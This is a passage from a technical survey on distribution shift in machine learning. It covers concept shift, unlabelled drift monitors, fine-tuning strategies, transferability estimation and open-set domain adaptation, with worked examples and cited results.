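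The simplest cause is a new definition of the label. Suppose a hospital used to count every return within 30 days as a readmission and now leaves out planned returns. The patients and their records are the same, but some labels change from yes to no. Official rules can also differ between places. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts whether a household receives food stamps, a form of US government aid. States have different eligibility rules, so two households with identical records may have different labels.

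People also change their behaviour, sometimes in response to the model. *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) points out that fraudsters adapt their strategies to fraud-detection models. Using such a model therefore weakens the pattern it learned.

A missing variable can cause concept shift even if nothing about the underlying process has changed. In the hospital example, 20% of emergency patients returned. Suppose that 25% of them lived alone, which the hospital did not record, and that 50% of those patients returned, compared with 10% of the others:

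25% × 50% + 75% × 10% = 20%

At a second hospital, 60% of emergency patients live alone. Each group returns at the same rate as before, but the overall rate is now

60% × 50% + 40% × 10% = 34%

A developer who sees only the type of admission will find that P(y|x) has risen from 20% to 34%. If both hospitals had recorded who lives alone, the problem would be only covariate shift, which weighting can correct.

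A hidden confounder is a missing variable that affects both the features and the label, such as poverty in the earlier example. Reddy and colleagues argue that changes in hidden confounders are common in real tables, where they can alter P(x), P(y), P(x|y) and P(y|x) all at once. They measured these four changes in eight datasets from the TableShift benchmark and found all four in every dataset. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because new rules combined with a new population could produce the same measurements. Their list of possible confounders is only suggestive, since they got it by asking a language model, GPT-4o.

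### Why unlabelled records cannot reveal it

Suppose a model has a single yes-or-no feature, x, and x = 1 for half of the records in both source and target. In the source, 80% of records with x = 1 have a positive label, so the model predicts "positive" for them. In the target, only 30% do, so the model's accuracy on these records falls from 80% to 30%.

As with the flipped cat and dog labels, the change does not affect any statistic of the inputs. The model's predictions and confidence scores depend only on x, so they do not change either.

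A few labels, on the other hand, are enough. Suppose the developer obtains labels for 20 target records with x = 1. If the old rate still held, about 16 would be positive, and the standard error of the observed share would be

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 20) ≈ 0.089

With the new rate, about 6 are positive. The observed share of 0.3 is 0.5 / 0.089 ≈ 5.6 standard errors below the old rate. If the rate had not changed, the chance of six or fewer positives would be about two in a million.

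Smaller changes need many more labels, because the number required grows with the inverse square of the change. To detect a fall from 0.8 to 0.7 at five standard errors, the developer would need 400 labels. Detection is also easier here because the developer knows to look at records with x = 1. With 20 columns, the change may affect only a small group of patients, and a random sample of 20 labels could miss it.

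### What a monitor without labels can detect

Tabular foundation models have the same limitation. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, built a monitor for them called CALD, which warns of falling accuracy without using target labels. It takes a batch of 128 new records and briefly retrains the last layers of the network with two goals. The network must still predict the correct labels of 128 source records, the "anchors", but must contradict its own original predictions for the new batch:

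total loss = loss on the anchor labels + loss for repeating the original predictions

If the new records resemble the source records, the two goals conflict, because the same layers have to keep their outputs for some inputs and change them for similar ones. The loss on the anchors therefore stays high. If the new records are very different, the network's outputs for them can change with little effect on the anchors, so the anchor loss is lower. The developer first runs this procedure on 50 ordinary source batches. The monitor then raises an alarm when the anchor loss for a new batch falls below the 5th percentile of those results.

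CALD therefore measures whether new inputs look different to the network, not whether its predictions are wrong. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on 14 shifts, using ordinary tables as well as images and texts that other networks had turned into columns of numbers. They called a shift harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points, and seven of the 14 were harmful. With the model TabICL, CALD flagged at least 99% of batches in six of the seven, including pictures in new styles, tissue slides and forest plots at a different elevation. In the seventh, which involved heart patients from other hospitals, it flagged 71%. With another model, TabPFN, it flagged only 19% of the tissue-slide batches and 46% of the bird-photograph batches.

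False alarms were common. On data about diabetes patients, the monitor raised an alarm for more than 90% of target batches with either model, although accuracy there was 2.3 points higher than in the source. A much simpler monitor, which tracks only the model's confidence in its top prediction, was nearly as good overall. Averaged over the seven harmful shifts, it raised an alarm for about 95% of batches, the same as CALD with TabICL. On the harmless shifts, it correctly raised no alarm for 45% of batches, compared with 57% for CALD.

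CALD and the model's confidence work better together. In a further test with TabPFN, the researchers raised an alarm only if both CALD and a drop in confidence indicated a harmful shift. The share of harmless shifts that correctly raised no alarm rose from 50% to 83%, while the share of harmful shifts detected fell only from 80% to 77%. However, this rule could miss harmful shifts if the model is overconfident.

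To test concept shift separately, Nguyen and colleagues swapped the class labels of the test records in ten datasets without changing the inputs. Accuracy fell by between 52 and 98 percentage points. They measured detection by AUC, here the chance that the monitor scores a shifted batch as more suspicious than an ordinary one. On nine of the ten datasets, the AUC stayed within 0.03 of its value with no shift. On the tenth it rose from 0.57 to 0.79, but only because their sampling had slightly altered the inputs. When they changed the class frequencies instead, the AUC was at least 0.92 on seven of the ten datasets, because a new mix of classes usually changes the mix of inputs.

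Swapping labels is an extreme case, chosen so that the inputs show no sign of the change. Real concept shifts often come with a change in the inputs, which monitoring may detect, but the developer would still need labels to find out whether P(y|x) had changed.

### How common it is

Concept shift seems to be common in tabular data. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied natural shifts in five tabular datasets with 86,000 model configurations and found that changes in P(y|x) were the most common kind. Performance dropped significantly in 169 source-target pairs, and a change in P(y|x) was the main reason in 80% of them. The study is usually called WhyShift, after its benchmark.

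Singh and colleagues also split a drop in performance into parts. To do this, researchers compare the model's errors on inputs that occur in both settings. They attribute any increase in these errors to changes in P(y|x) and the rest of the drop to changes in P(x).

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, extended this work to 7,650 pairs. They used US census data from 51 areas, nearly all of them states, and trained on one area and tested on another. This gave 51 × 50 = 2,550 pairs for each of three yes-or-no questions:

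- Does a working adult earn more than $50,000 a year?
- Does a person aged 18 to 35 live at the same address as a year ago?
- Does a person on a low income have public health insurance?

Changes in P(y|x) again accounted for most of the loss. This is plausible because people with the same age, education and occupation earn different amounts in different states, and the records omit local cost of living and state policy.

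Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, found similar evidence in three medical datasets. Weighting the source records to match the target inputs recovered at most 15% of the lost performance, and sometimes made performance worse. Weighting for label shift recovered less than 25% on average. This doesn't prove that concept shift caused the rest of the loss, because weighting can also fail when there are too few records, as the researchers suggest for the input weighting.

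None of these studies shows how common concept shift is in general. Performance had clearly fallen in all 169 pairs, and much of the data comes from the US census. Images may be different, because people usually agree on what a photograph shows wherever it was taken. Zeng and colleagues give this as the reason image recognition research has concentrated on changes in P(x).

### Tracing the change to particular features

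With some target labels, a developer can also look for the features whose link to the label has changed. Lyu and colleagues keep the source model fixed and learn a correction to it. For a yes-or-no label, the correction applies to the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of yes divided by the probability of no:

target log-odds = source log-odds + δ₁x₁ + δ₂x₂ + … + δₖxₖ

The developer chooses the corrections δ to minimise the loss on the target labels plus a penalty proportional to the sum of their absolute values. The penalty sets most corrections to zero, and the features with nonzero corrections are the likely sources of the shift. In the earlier example, the positive rate for x = 1 fell from 0.8 to 0.3, so the log-odds fell from 1.39 to −0.85. If the rate for x = 0 stayed the same, a single correction of about −2.23 would make the model match the new rates.

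Some features may receive a correction by chance. One version of the method therefore adds an artificial copy of every feature, with the same correlations as the original but no information of its own about the label. It selects a feature only if the correction for the original is clearly more important than the correction for the copy. The researchers tested this on medical records whose labels they had altered, so they knew which features had shifted. When only a few features had shifted, the method ranked them above the others with an average AUC of 0.86 to 0.99, compared with 0.64 to 0.83 for three alternatives. On one dataset, it found more than half of the shifted features with 100 target labels and more than 85% with 500.

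On the three medical datasets with their natural shifts, correcting fewer than a third of the features recovered 90% of the lost accuracy. The researchers also found 87 cases in which an income model did worse in another state, and could repair all of them by correcting fewer than half of the features, and many by correcting fewer than 5%.

One model for predicting COVID-19 hospitalisation was trained before the Omicron variant appeared and applied afterwards. The feature that most needed correcting was respiratory failure, which had become less strongly associated with hospitalisation. This fits other evidence that Omicron infects lung cells less effectively.

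In a second case, which is harder to judge, a model that predicted lupus, an autoimmune disease, from gene activity had an AUC of 1.0 for people of European ancestry but 0.84 for people of Asian ancestry. The method selected six of 1,000 genes using data from only 256 people. Lyu and colleagues caution that the method identifies differences in prediction, not biological causes. If the real cause is missing from the data, the method may select recorded features that are correlated with it.

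### Fine-tuning on a few target labels

The most direct remedy is to fine-tune the source model, which means to continue training it on labelled target records. With few labels, the developer has to decide how far to move away from the source model. A simple case is to estimate the positive rate for x = 1 by mixing the rates observed in the two settings:

estimate = α × target rate + (1 − α) × source rate

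Suppose the source has so many records that its rate is almost exact. If the true rate has changed by Δ, the source rate is wrong by Δ. The target rate is correct on average, but with n labels it has a variance of v = p(1 − p) / n, where p is the true target rate. The expected squared error of the mixture is (1 − α)²Δ² + α²v, which is smallest when

α = Δ² / (Δ² + v)

If the developer has 20 target labels and the rate has fallen from 0.8 to 0.3, the best α is 0.96, so the developer should almost ignore the source. If the rate has only fallen to 0.75, the best α is 0.21 and the typical error is 4.4 percentage points, compared with 5 for the source rate alone and 9.7 for the target labels alone. The developer doesn't know Δ, the size of the change, and needs some further labels to check how much fine-tuning helps.

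Zeng and colleagues tested fine-tuning on their 7,650 pairs. They wrote out each census record's features as text ("The [feature name] is [value]") and used a language model to turn the text into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers. They trained a small neural network on the embeddings of 20,000 source records, then fine-tuned it on 32 labelled target records. They hoped the language model's general knowledge would partly make up for missing variables.

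The table shows how often the network beat every method that used the ordinary columns, counting only pairs where the best method led by more than one percentage point.

| Question | Embeddings, not fine-tuned | Embeddings, fine-tuned on 32 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 85% | 86% |
| Same address | 78% | 86% |
| Public insurance | 45% | 56% |

Fine-tuning helped most where P(y|x) had changed most. For the insurance question, it raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by an average of 1.2 points over all pairs and 5.4 points over the 500 pairs with the strongest concept shift. Before fine-tuning, the embeddings had done worse on these 500 pairs than the ordinary columns. Afterwards, the network scored 2.2 points higher than XGBoost, the tree-based method.

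The researchers used 64 target labels in total, 32 for fine-tuning and another 32 to choose the settings of every model, including those they did not fine-tune. They also tried using all 64 to choose settings. Using half for fine-tuning was clearly better for the address and insurance questions but made little difference for income. Updating the whole network usually worked about as well as techniques that update only a small part of it.

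The comparison with other AI models is out of date. It included an early version of TabPFN, restricted to 1,024 source records, and GPT-4o mini with 32 target examples in its prompt. Much stronger models have since replaced both. The finding that a few dozen labels help most when concept shift is strong depends less on which models were available at the time.

### Collecting the missing variable

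If a missing variable caused the shift, recording it may solve the problem without any target labels. But the developer needs the variable in both settings and must retrain the model on source records that include it. In the example of patients who live alone, a model with the extra column would learn return rates of 50% and 10%, and would correctly predict an overall rate of 34% for emergency patients at the second hospital.

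Often only a proxy is available, a recorded variable correlated with the missing one. Suppose the hospital notes whether a patient has named an emergency contact. If 80% of patients who live alone have no contact, compared with 20% of the others, the source return rates are about 33% for patients without a contact and 13% for those with one. At the second hospital, 56% of emergency patients have no contact, so the model predicts an overall return rate of about 24%. This is closer to the true 34% than the original 20% was, but still well below it. The return rate in each group is higher than the model predicts because a larger share of each group lives alone than in the source data.

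Reddy and colleagues used artificial data with a known hidden confounder and found that adding more proxies for it reduced both the prediction error and the remaining concept shift. In a simpler example, y increased with x within each setting, but a regression on the pooled data had a negative slope because the confounder had shifted both variables between settings. Adding a summary of each setting's inputs to the regression, such as their mean and spread, was enough to recover the right direction.

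Such a summary needs no target labels, so unlabelled records can help when the hidden confounder also changes the inputs. The developer needs several source settings to learn how the inputs and the link change together, and must assume that the same pattern holds in the target. In the label-swapping experiment, the summary would have been useless because the inputs did not change.

### Recent data and gradual drift

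When the link between features and labels changes over time, developers often retrain on recent records. Retraining needs a steady supply of new labels, which may arrive late, as they do for 30-day readmissions.

Discarding older records also leaves less data to learn from. Helli and colleagues compared models trained on all past periods with models trained only on the latest one, testing both on later periods. On eight artificial datasets with strong shifts, training on the latest period alone worked better. TabPFN, for example, had an F1 score of 0.574 with the latest period and 0.467 with all periods when the dates were left out. On ten real datasets, training on all periods worked better, and TabPFN scored 0.668, compared with 0.637 for the latest period alone. The other four types of model showed the same pattern.

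Drift-Resilient TabPFN is designed to learn how the link between features and labels is changing and to continue the trend. It was trained on millions of artificial tables. Each table was generated by a structural causal model, a set of equations that computes every variable from its causes and random noise. A second causal model gradually changed the strength of a few of these causal links over time. On a real table, the network uses labelled records from several past periods, each marked with its period, to predict labels for later periods. It needs no labelled records from those later periods.

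On the artificial test datasets, accuracy in later periods was 75.4%, compared with 66.5% for the best alternative. On the real datasets, the advantage was smaller (73.6% against 71.2%), and the AUC was almost the same (0.822 and 0.820). Helli and colleagues attribute the larger advantage on the artificial datasets partly to their stronger shifts, and note that real shifts are more complex and harder to extrapolate.

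Nguyen and colleagues later tested Drift-Resilient TabPFN on their own collection of shifts. Its average accuracy on the target was 1.4 points lower than standard TabPFN's, and 2.2 points lower on the harmful shifts. It improved accuracy in only two of the eight tests with harmful shifts, and was 8 points worse on pictures in new styles. Every shift that harmed the standard model also harmed this one.

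That test provides little evidence about gradual change, because most of the shifts were sudden moves to new places, groups or kinds of picture, with no trend to extrapolate. The standard model was also a more recent version of TabPFN, which may account for part of the gap. The results do show that a model built for one kind of shift can do worse on another, so a developer needs some reason to expect gradual drift before choosing a model designed for it.

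### Relying on a mechanism that stays fixed

Other methods assume that some causal mechanism is the same everywhere, and try to build the model on that mechanism alone. The argument for this is strongest when the features include all the important causes of the label. If smoking damages the lungs in the same way in two cities, a model that relies on smoking should work in both, but one that relies on which clinic a patient attends may fail when the clinics change their policies. These methods need no data from the target, but they do need either several source settings, to see which relationships stay the same, or knowledge about which features are causes.

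Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is a well-known example. It looks for a representation of the inputs for which the same head is best in every source setting. A related method, VREX, penalises differences in average loss between settings. Reddy and colleagues compared both with ordinary training on tables from TableShift. Average accuracy on the target was 77.0% for XGBoost and 73.3% for an ordinary neural network, but only 64.9% for IRM and 63.1% for VREX. These figures are averages over five random choices of hyperparameters, so they may understate what careful tuning could achieve. However, the TableShift study described earlier did tune its methods, and none of them consistently beat ordinary tree models.

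Choosing only causal features did not help either. For all five methods that Reddy and colleagues tested, a model with every available feature was more accurate on the target than one restricted to features that are clearly causes of the label. With XGBoost, accuracy was 77.0% with every feature and 69.9% with the restricted set. They cite an earlier benchmark by Nastl and Hardt, which found the same on 16 datasets. When Reddy and colleagues added features that are arguably causes to the restricted set, using every feature was better for only two of the five methods.

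Hidden confounding is one explanation. A feature that does not cause the label may still contain information about a missing variable that does, and removing the feature then makes the model worse in both settings. Reddy and colleagues also present a proof that, under hidden confounding, a model should learn the relationships specific to each setting. The proof is less general than they suggest, because it relies on two inequalities that can both hold only when both are equalities. If x is always 1 at one hospital and always 0 at another, and the two have different return rates, then x predicts returns in the pooled data but not within either hospital, which contradicts their formula. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the proof.

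Good average results also don't guarantee that non-causal features are safe. A model may use a treatment as a sign of severe illness because doctors give it only to very ill patients, and then fail badly if the treatment becomes routine. Benchmarks include few such changes, so a developer who expects one may still prefer a causal model that is less accurate on average.

A narrower assumption, that only testing habits change, may be easier to defend. Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, consider hospitals where doctors order different laboratory tests or order them at different times. They assume that the patients' underlying health has the same distribution, and that survival depends in the same way on health and on the pattern of testing. The link between the recorded results and survival can still change, because at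 one hospital a missing test may mean that the patient seemed well, while at another it may mean that the laboratory was closed.

Their network predicts survival and also when the next test will take place and which tests it will include, so its internal representation has to take account of testing habits. Using records of 31,692 intensive-care patients, with 21 kinds of laboratory test, they trained models on weekday admissions and evaluated them on weekend admissions. They report that predictions were more accurate and more robust to this change when the model included the testing process. But both groups came from a single hospital, so the change was probably smaller than a move to another hospital would bring. Their theoretical argument also requires the change to be extremely small, which they consider unlikely between different medical settings.

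## Same features, new labels

In Case 2, the inputs are of the same kind as before, but the labels are new. The old model still runs, but it predicts the old labels. How much of it a developer can reuse depends on how the model is built and on what they know about the new labels. They may have labelled examples of the new classes, unlabelled inputs from classes that partly overlap with the old ones, or only a description of each new class.

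### Why the old head is useless and the backbone may not be

The head of a neural network has one row of weights, w, and one constant, b, for each class. It applies them to z, the list of numbers that the backbone produces:

score for class k = wₖ · z + bₖ

The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials.

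In ResNet-50, a common image network, z has 2,048 numbers, so a head for 1,000 object names has 1,000 rows and about two million parameters. If a hospital wants to sort X-rays into five complications, none of those rows represents pneumonia, and there is no way to tell which combination of them would. The developer therefore replaces the head with one that has five rows and 5 × 2,049 = 10,245 parameters. The developer can keep the backbone because none of its more than 23 million parameters belongs to a particular class.

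According to *Taskonomy* (Zamir, Sax and colleagues, 2018), the representation z must contain the information that the new task needs, and a small network must be able to extract that information easily. The raw image always contains the information, but a small network can rarely extract it easily. A backbone trained only to tell ripe fruit from unripe may leave out shape, which a new task might need, because it can rely on colour. A backbone trained on 1,000 kinds of object has had to represent edges, textures and shapes, which many other tasks also need.

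The logistic regression from the hospital example has no backbone to keep, because its weights map the columns directly to the label.

### Training on labelled examples

With labelled examples of the new classes, the developer has three main options after replacing the head:

- *Linear probing* trains the new head and leaves the backbone frozen. It is cheap, because the developer can compute z once for each example and store it.
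- *Full fine-tuning* trains the head and the backbone together.
- *LP-FT* trains the head alone until it works well, then trains everything.

Full fine-tuning can adapt the backbone to the new task, but it can also damage features that were already good. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) explains this with a two-dimensional example. Here is a version with numbers. Each input has two parts, x₁ and x₂, and the correct answer is y = 2x₁ + 2x₂. The backbone computes z = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and pretraining has set b₁ and b₂ to 1. The head multiplies z by a single number, v. In every labelled example, x₂ is zero.

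Linear probing keeps the backbone fixed and finds v = 2, which is correct for every input. Full fine-tuning starts with an untrained head, say v = 0, and adjusts v and b₁ together until their product is 2. It never adjusts b₂, because the examples contain no information about x₂. With small training steps, it ends at about v = 1.25 and b₁ = 1.60. The model then predicts the labelled examples perfectly, but for an input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 it gives 1.25 instead of 2.

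LP-FT avoids the problem in this example. Once the head reaches v = 2, the error is zero, so the second stage of training changes nothing. Real features are never perfect, so the second stage will change them somewhat, but usually by less than if the head had started from scratch.

Kumar and colleagues tested the three options on six image tasks. They measured accuracy on new images like the labelled ones and on ten collections that differed from them. For example, they trained one model to name objects in sketches, then tested it on photographs, clip art and paintings. The table shows average accuracy.

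| Method | Images like the labelled ones | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| LP-FT | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The difference was large for the model trained on sketches, whose accuracy on the other styles was 55.5% with full fine-tuning, 79.7% with linear probing and 80.7% with LP-FT.

Training for too long doesn't explain the gap. When the researchers used the shifted images to choose the learning rate and stopping point, full fine-tuning still reached only 61.3%, while linear probing reached 67.1%. They also measured how far the features moved on one of the tasks. Full fine-tuning moved them more for images like the labelled ones than for shifted images, as the explanation predicts, though the difference was small (0.0188 against 0.0167). LP-FT moved the features less than a tenth as far for both kinds of image.

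In the experiment, the labels are new to the pretrained network, and the inputs then shift while those labels stay the same. If the inputs in use will resemble the labelled examples, this shift doesn't occur and full fine-tuning has the advantage over linear probing. For two of the ten shifted collections, researchers had tried to reproduce the original images closely, and full fine-tuning beat linear probing on both. Linear probing also needs good features. With an older pretraining method that produced weaker features, full fine-tuning could do better even on shifted images.

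### Newer tests of the same advice

Later studies support the explanation but not a general rule. Chen, Ghoukasian and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, studied organisations that train a shared model without pooling their data and then fine-tune it separately. On pictures in several styles, LP-FT reached 57.5% accuracy on the other organisations' data, against 42.5% for full fine-tuning, and 68.5% against 64.9% on each organisation's own data. A penalty for moving parameters away from their starting values did nearly as well on the other organisations' data, at 56.1%, so much of the benefit may come from changing the model less. The labels stayed the same, so the study tests the damage from fine-tuning but not the transfer to new labels.

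Molecules are a harder test, because the new labels have little to do with the pretraining. *RoFt-Mol* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of fine-tuning on tasks such as predicting whether a molecule is toxic. One of the networks, Mole-BERT, was pretrained on unlabelled molecules, partly by filling in hidden atoms. On test molecules with unfamiliar structures, its average AUC over eight yes-or-no tasks was 73.8% with full fine-tuning, 72.7% with LP-FT and 71.5% with linear probing. The paper concludes that the general features did not contain enough of the information the tasks required. With only 50 or 100 labelled molecules, LP-FT was among the worst methods.

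A better method for yes-or-no tasks with so few labels was to average the parameters of the network before and after fine-tuning:

θ = (1 − α) × θ_pretrained + α × θ_fine-tuned

where α is between 0 and 1 and the developer chooses it on held-out examples. For a different network that had learned from labelled molecules, updating only some of the layers worked best, with an average AUC of 76.3% compared with 74.0% for full fine-tuning.

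Results on medical images are also mixed. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2025) tested large pretrained networks on recognising dividing cells in tissue slides. On slides from unfamiliar domains, linear probing had an AUC of only 0.61 to 0.66. The best network reached 0.88 with LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and adds a small correction to some of them. The correction is the product of two thin matrices. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, matrices of width 8 have 16,000 parameters to train, instead of the million in the full table.

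*Beyond Classification* (2026) covers the related task of locating dividing cells. On unfamiliar slides, the best frozen foundation model had an F1 score of 0.735, slightly ahead of a fine-tuned ResNet-50 with 0.719, although the ResNet-50 had been better on familiar slides. This comparison doesn't show that freezing the backbone helps, because the two networks are different. A frozen ResNet-50 reached at most 0.693, so fine-tuning helped this network even on unfamiliar slides.

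Most of the evidence is against retraining the whole network when there are very few labels. *FACT* (2026) argues that linear probing is usually better than full fine-tuning when the developer can choose only a few examples to label. *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) found that full fine-tuning often made large image networks much worse when target data were limited, even if the head was trained first.

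Linear probing can give a poor result even when the backbone has the information, because the last layers may have specialised in the pretraining task. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) found that when new images differed greatly from the pretraining images, a head attached to a middle layer did better than one attached to the last. Trying several layers takes little compute, since the network has to process each image only once.

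### A map of which tasks help which

The choice of source task matters as much as the choice of training method. Zamir and colleagues built *Taskonomy* to measure how useful the features from one visual task are for another. They collected four million indoor images from about 600 buildings and labeled each one for 26 tasks, such as finding edges, estimating the distance to each point, and naming the type of room. Every task used the same images, so differences in the inputs could not affect the comparison.

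They trained a separate network for each task on 120,000 of the images. They then froze each network's backbone, attached a small two-layer network, and trained only the new part on a different task, with at most 16,000 images. They kept the new part small because a large one could have learned the target task by itself, which would have concealed how much the old features contributed. They also combined the features of several source tasks. In all, they trained about 3,000 transfers, which took 47,886 hours of GPU time.

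The errors for different tasks are in different units, so the researchers compared sources by how often each gave the better result. If features from task A beat features from task B on 80% of test images, A scored 80 / 20 = 4 against B. They combined these ratios into a single score for each pair of source and target, then used an optimisation program to decide which tasks were worth labelling in full and which could use features from other tasks.

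The tasks formed four intuitive groups: flat image properties such as edges, three-dimensional shape, simple geometry such as vanishing points, and meaning, such as the type of scene. Some individual results were less obvious. Features learned for predicting surface normals, the directions that surfaces face, transferred better to predicting distances than the reverse, even though one can calculate normals from distances by taking a derivative.

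For a set of ten tasks, using the map reduced the number of labelled examples needed by about two thirds, with nearly the same performance as training each network separately. The map was also fairly accurate on other images. Its ranking of sources correlated with the actual ranking at 0.86 on a large collection of scenes and at 0.82 on ImageNet, a collection of object photographs.

However, the map covers only tasks that people had already defined, on indoor images, and other networks produced some of its labels. A developer with a new task also has to train transfers from every source to place it on the map. *Representation Similarity Analysis for Efficient Task taxonomy & Transfer Learning* (2019) proposed a method that needs less computation because it compares the features of two trained networks directly instead of training transfers.

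### Negative transfer and attempts to predict it

Sometimes the target result is worse than it would have been without the source, which is called negative transfer. Detecting it requires a control, the same network trained from random starting values. Sorkhei, Matsoukas and colleagues (2025), in *k-NN as a Simple and Effective Estimator of Transferability*, measure the gain as

(accuracy with pretraining − accuracy without) / accuracy with pretraining

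If a pretrained network reaches 80% accuracy and an untrained one reaches 84%, the relative gain is −5%, though 80% may look like a success on its own.

Negative transfer still happens with current models. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Self-Supervised 3D Medical Vision Foundation Models and Transferability Estimation*, fine-tuned 21 pretrained networks and two untrained ones on 14 tasks with 3D medical scans. One untrained network came second out of 23 at estimating a patient's age from a brain scan and third at estimating the time since a stroke. On both tasks, it beat all seven networks of the same design that were pretrained on a full collection of about 114,000 head-and-neck scans. It ranked near the bottom at outlining kidney tumours and brain arteries.

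Pretraining on data similar to the task's did not guarantee a better result. The age task used T1-weighted MRI scans, but a network pretrained only on scans of that type did worse on it than one pretrained on the full mixture. No network was among the top three on all 14 tasks, and the nine tasks that involved outlining structures had seven different winners.

Fine-tuning 23 networks to find the best one is expensive, so researchers have proposed many transferability scores. Most of them run each pretrained network once over the labelled target examples and measure how well its features separate the classes. Researchers usually judge a score by comparing its ranking of networks with the true ranking after fine-tuning, using Kendall's tau:

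τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

A perfect ranking has a τ of 1 and a random one has about 0. If the true order is A, B, C and the score ranks them A, C, B, two pairs are in the right order and one is in the wrong order, so τ is 1/3. A common weighted version gives more importance to the best networks.

The popular scores have done badly in recent evaluations. *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric* (Singh, Hess and Vanschoren, 2025) examined a standard benchmark of 11 image networks. The best score, LogME, had an average weighted τ of 0.57. A fixed ranking that ignored the target data and roughly put larger networks first reached 0.91. The benchmark includes several sizes of the same two designs, and the largest one nearly always won. When the researchers removed the extra sizes, every score fell below 0.6 on all but two of the datasets. Good results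 on this benchmark are therefore weak evidence that a score can match a network to a task.

Sorkhei and colleagues compared 23 measures in over 42,000 experiments, with a more varied set of networks. No existing measure worked well in every setting. Of the existing measures, GBC was the best at predicting final accuracy when both the images and the task changed, but among the weakest when only the images changed. Kazemi, Rezvani and Baktashmotlagh (2025), in *Benchmarking Transferability*, also found that how well such measures performed varied with the setting.

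A much simpler method did better than all 23. Sorkhei and colleagues set aside 20% of the labelled target examples and classified each by its 200 nearest neighbours among the rest, measuring distance with the pretrained network's features. They used this classifier's accuracy as the score. The method may work because it closely resembles the target task.

Tang and colleagues designed a score for medical scans and tested how well it could shortlist three networks. Its average τ was 0.43 for outlining tasks and 0.35 for the others, so it put roughly 72% and 68% of pairs in the right order. The shortlist included the best network in four of the nine outlining tasks, while a random shortlist would include it about 13% of the time. It missed the best network on all five non-outlining tasks, as a random shortlist would about half the time. On the seven outlining tasks where the researchers recorded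 the time, using the shortlist saved 86% of the computing time. A developer can reasonably use such a score to drop the weakest candidates, but should still fine-tune several and include an untrained network.

### Unlabelled images and partly shared classes

Suppose the source has labelled pictures of cats, dogs and horses, while the target has unlabelled pictures, and some of the classes may differ. Researchers distinguish several versions of this problem.

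| Version | Relation between the label sets | Example of target classes |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-set | The same classes | cat, dog, horse |
| Partial | The target lacks some source classes | dog, horse |
| Open-set | The target has extra classes | cat, dog, horse, zebra |
| Universal | The developer does not know the relation | perhaps dog, horse, zebra |

Definitions of open-set adaptation vary somewhat. According to *A Brief Review of Domain Adaptation* (2020), the original version allowed the source and target domains each to have classes the other lacked, and a later version removed the extra source classes.

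*A Sample Selection Approach for Universal Domain Adaptation* (2020) measures the overlap between source and target classes by dividing the number of shared classes by the total number of distinct classes across both. With cat, dog and horse in the source and dog, horse and zebra in the target, two of the four classes are shared, so the overlap is 0.5. The usual goal is to label the dogs and horses correctly and mark the zebras as "unknown", since the label "zebra" appears nowhere in the data.

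The alignment methods described earlier, which give the representation z the same distribution in both settings, can make this problem worse. Suppose the source contains dogs, horses and cats in equal proportions, and the target contains dogs, horses and zebras in equal proportions. If alignment matches dogs with dogs and horses with horses, it must match zebras with cats to make the two distributions identical, and the head will then label every zebra "cat". The only other way to match the distributions perfectly is to move some dogs or horses to the wrong place. Before alignment, the model might have confused zebras with horses, which is a more natural mistake.

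Partial adaptation, an extreme case of the differing class frequencies discussed earlier, has the same difficulty. If a third of the source pictures are cats and the target is half dogs and half horses, perfect alignment still matches a third of the target pictures with the source's cats.

Methods for universal adaptation therefore try to align only the shared classes. *Adversarial Network with Multiple Classifiers for Open Set Domain Adaptation* (2020) describes one early method, the Universal Adaptation Network, which weights each picture by how similar it looks to pictures from the other setting and how uncertain the model's prediction is. Ideally, pictures of cats and zebras get low weights and have little effect on the alignment.

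The model must then reject the zebras, which an ordinary classification head cannot do. Zhang, Liu and Suen point out that softmax probabilities add up to one over the known classes, so a model can be very confident about an input that belongs to none of them. If the model scores a zebra 0 for cat, 1 for dog and 4 for horse, the softmax gives "horse" a probability of 94%.

One remedy is to reject any picture whose highest probability is below a threshold. *Deep Joint Distribution Optimal Transport for Universal Domain Adaptation on Time Series* (2025) sets this threshold automatically from the highest probabilities in each batch. A threshold would have to be above 94% to reject the zebra in the example, but it might then also reject many real horses.

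Another remedy is to add an "unknown" row to the head, so two shared classes become three possible answers. *Tackling Dimensional Collapse toward Comprehensive Universal Domain Adaptation* (2024) defines the task this way. Since there are no labelled unknowns, training has to create the distinction indirectly. In an open-set method by Saito and co-authors, the head is trained to give every target picture a 50% chance of being unknown, while the backbone is trained to push that probability away from 50% in either direction. Pictures that resemble a source class tend to move towards it, and the rest towards "unknown". However, *From Big to Small* (2022) notes that this kind of training needs prior information about the open classes.

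As with the flipped cat and dog labels, we can't tell which change has happened from unlabelled pictures alone. A striped animal with hooves might belong to a new class, which is a change in the label space, or it might be how horses look in the target, which is a change in P(x|y). Every rejection method assumes that members of known classes still look more like the source data than members of unknown classes do.

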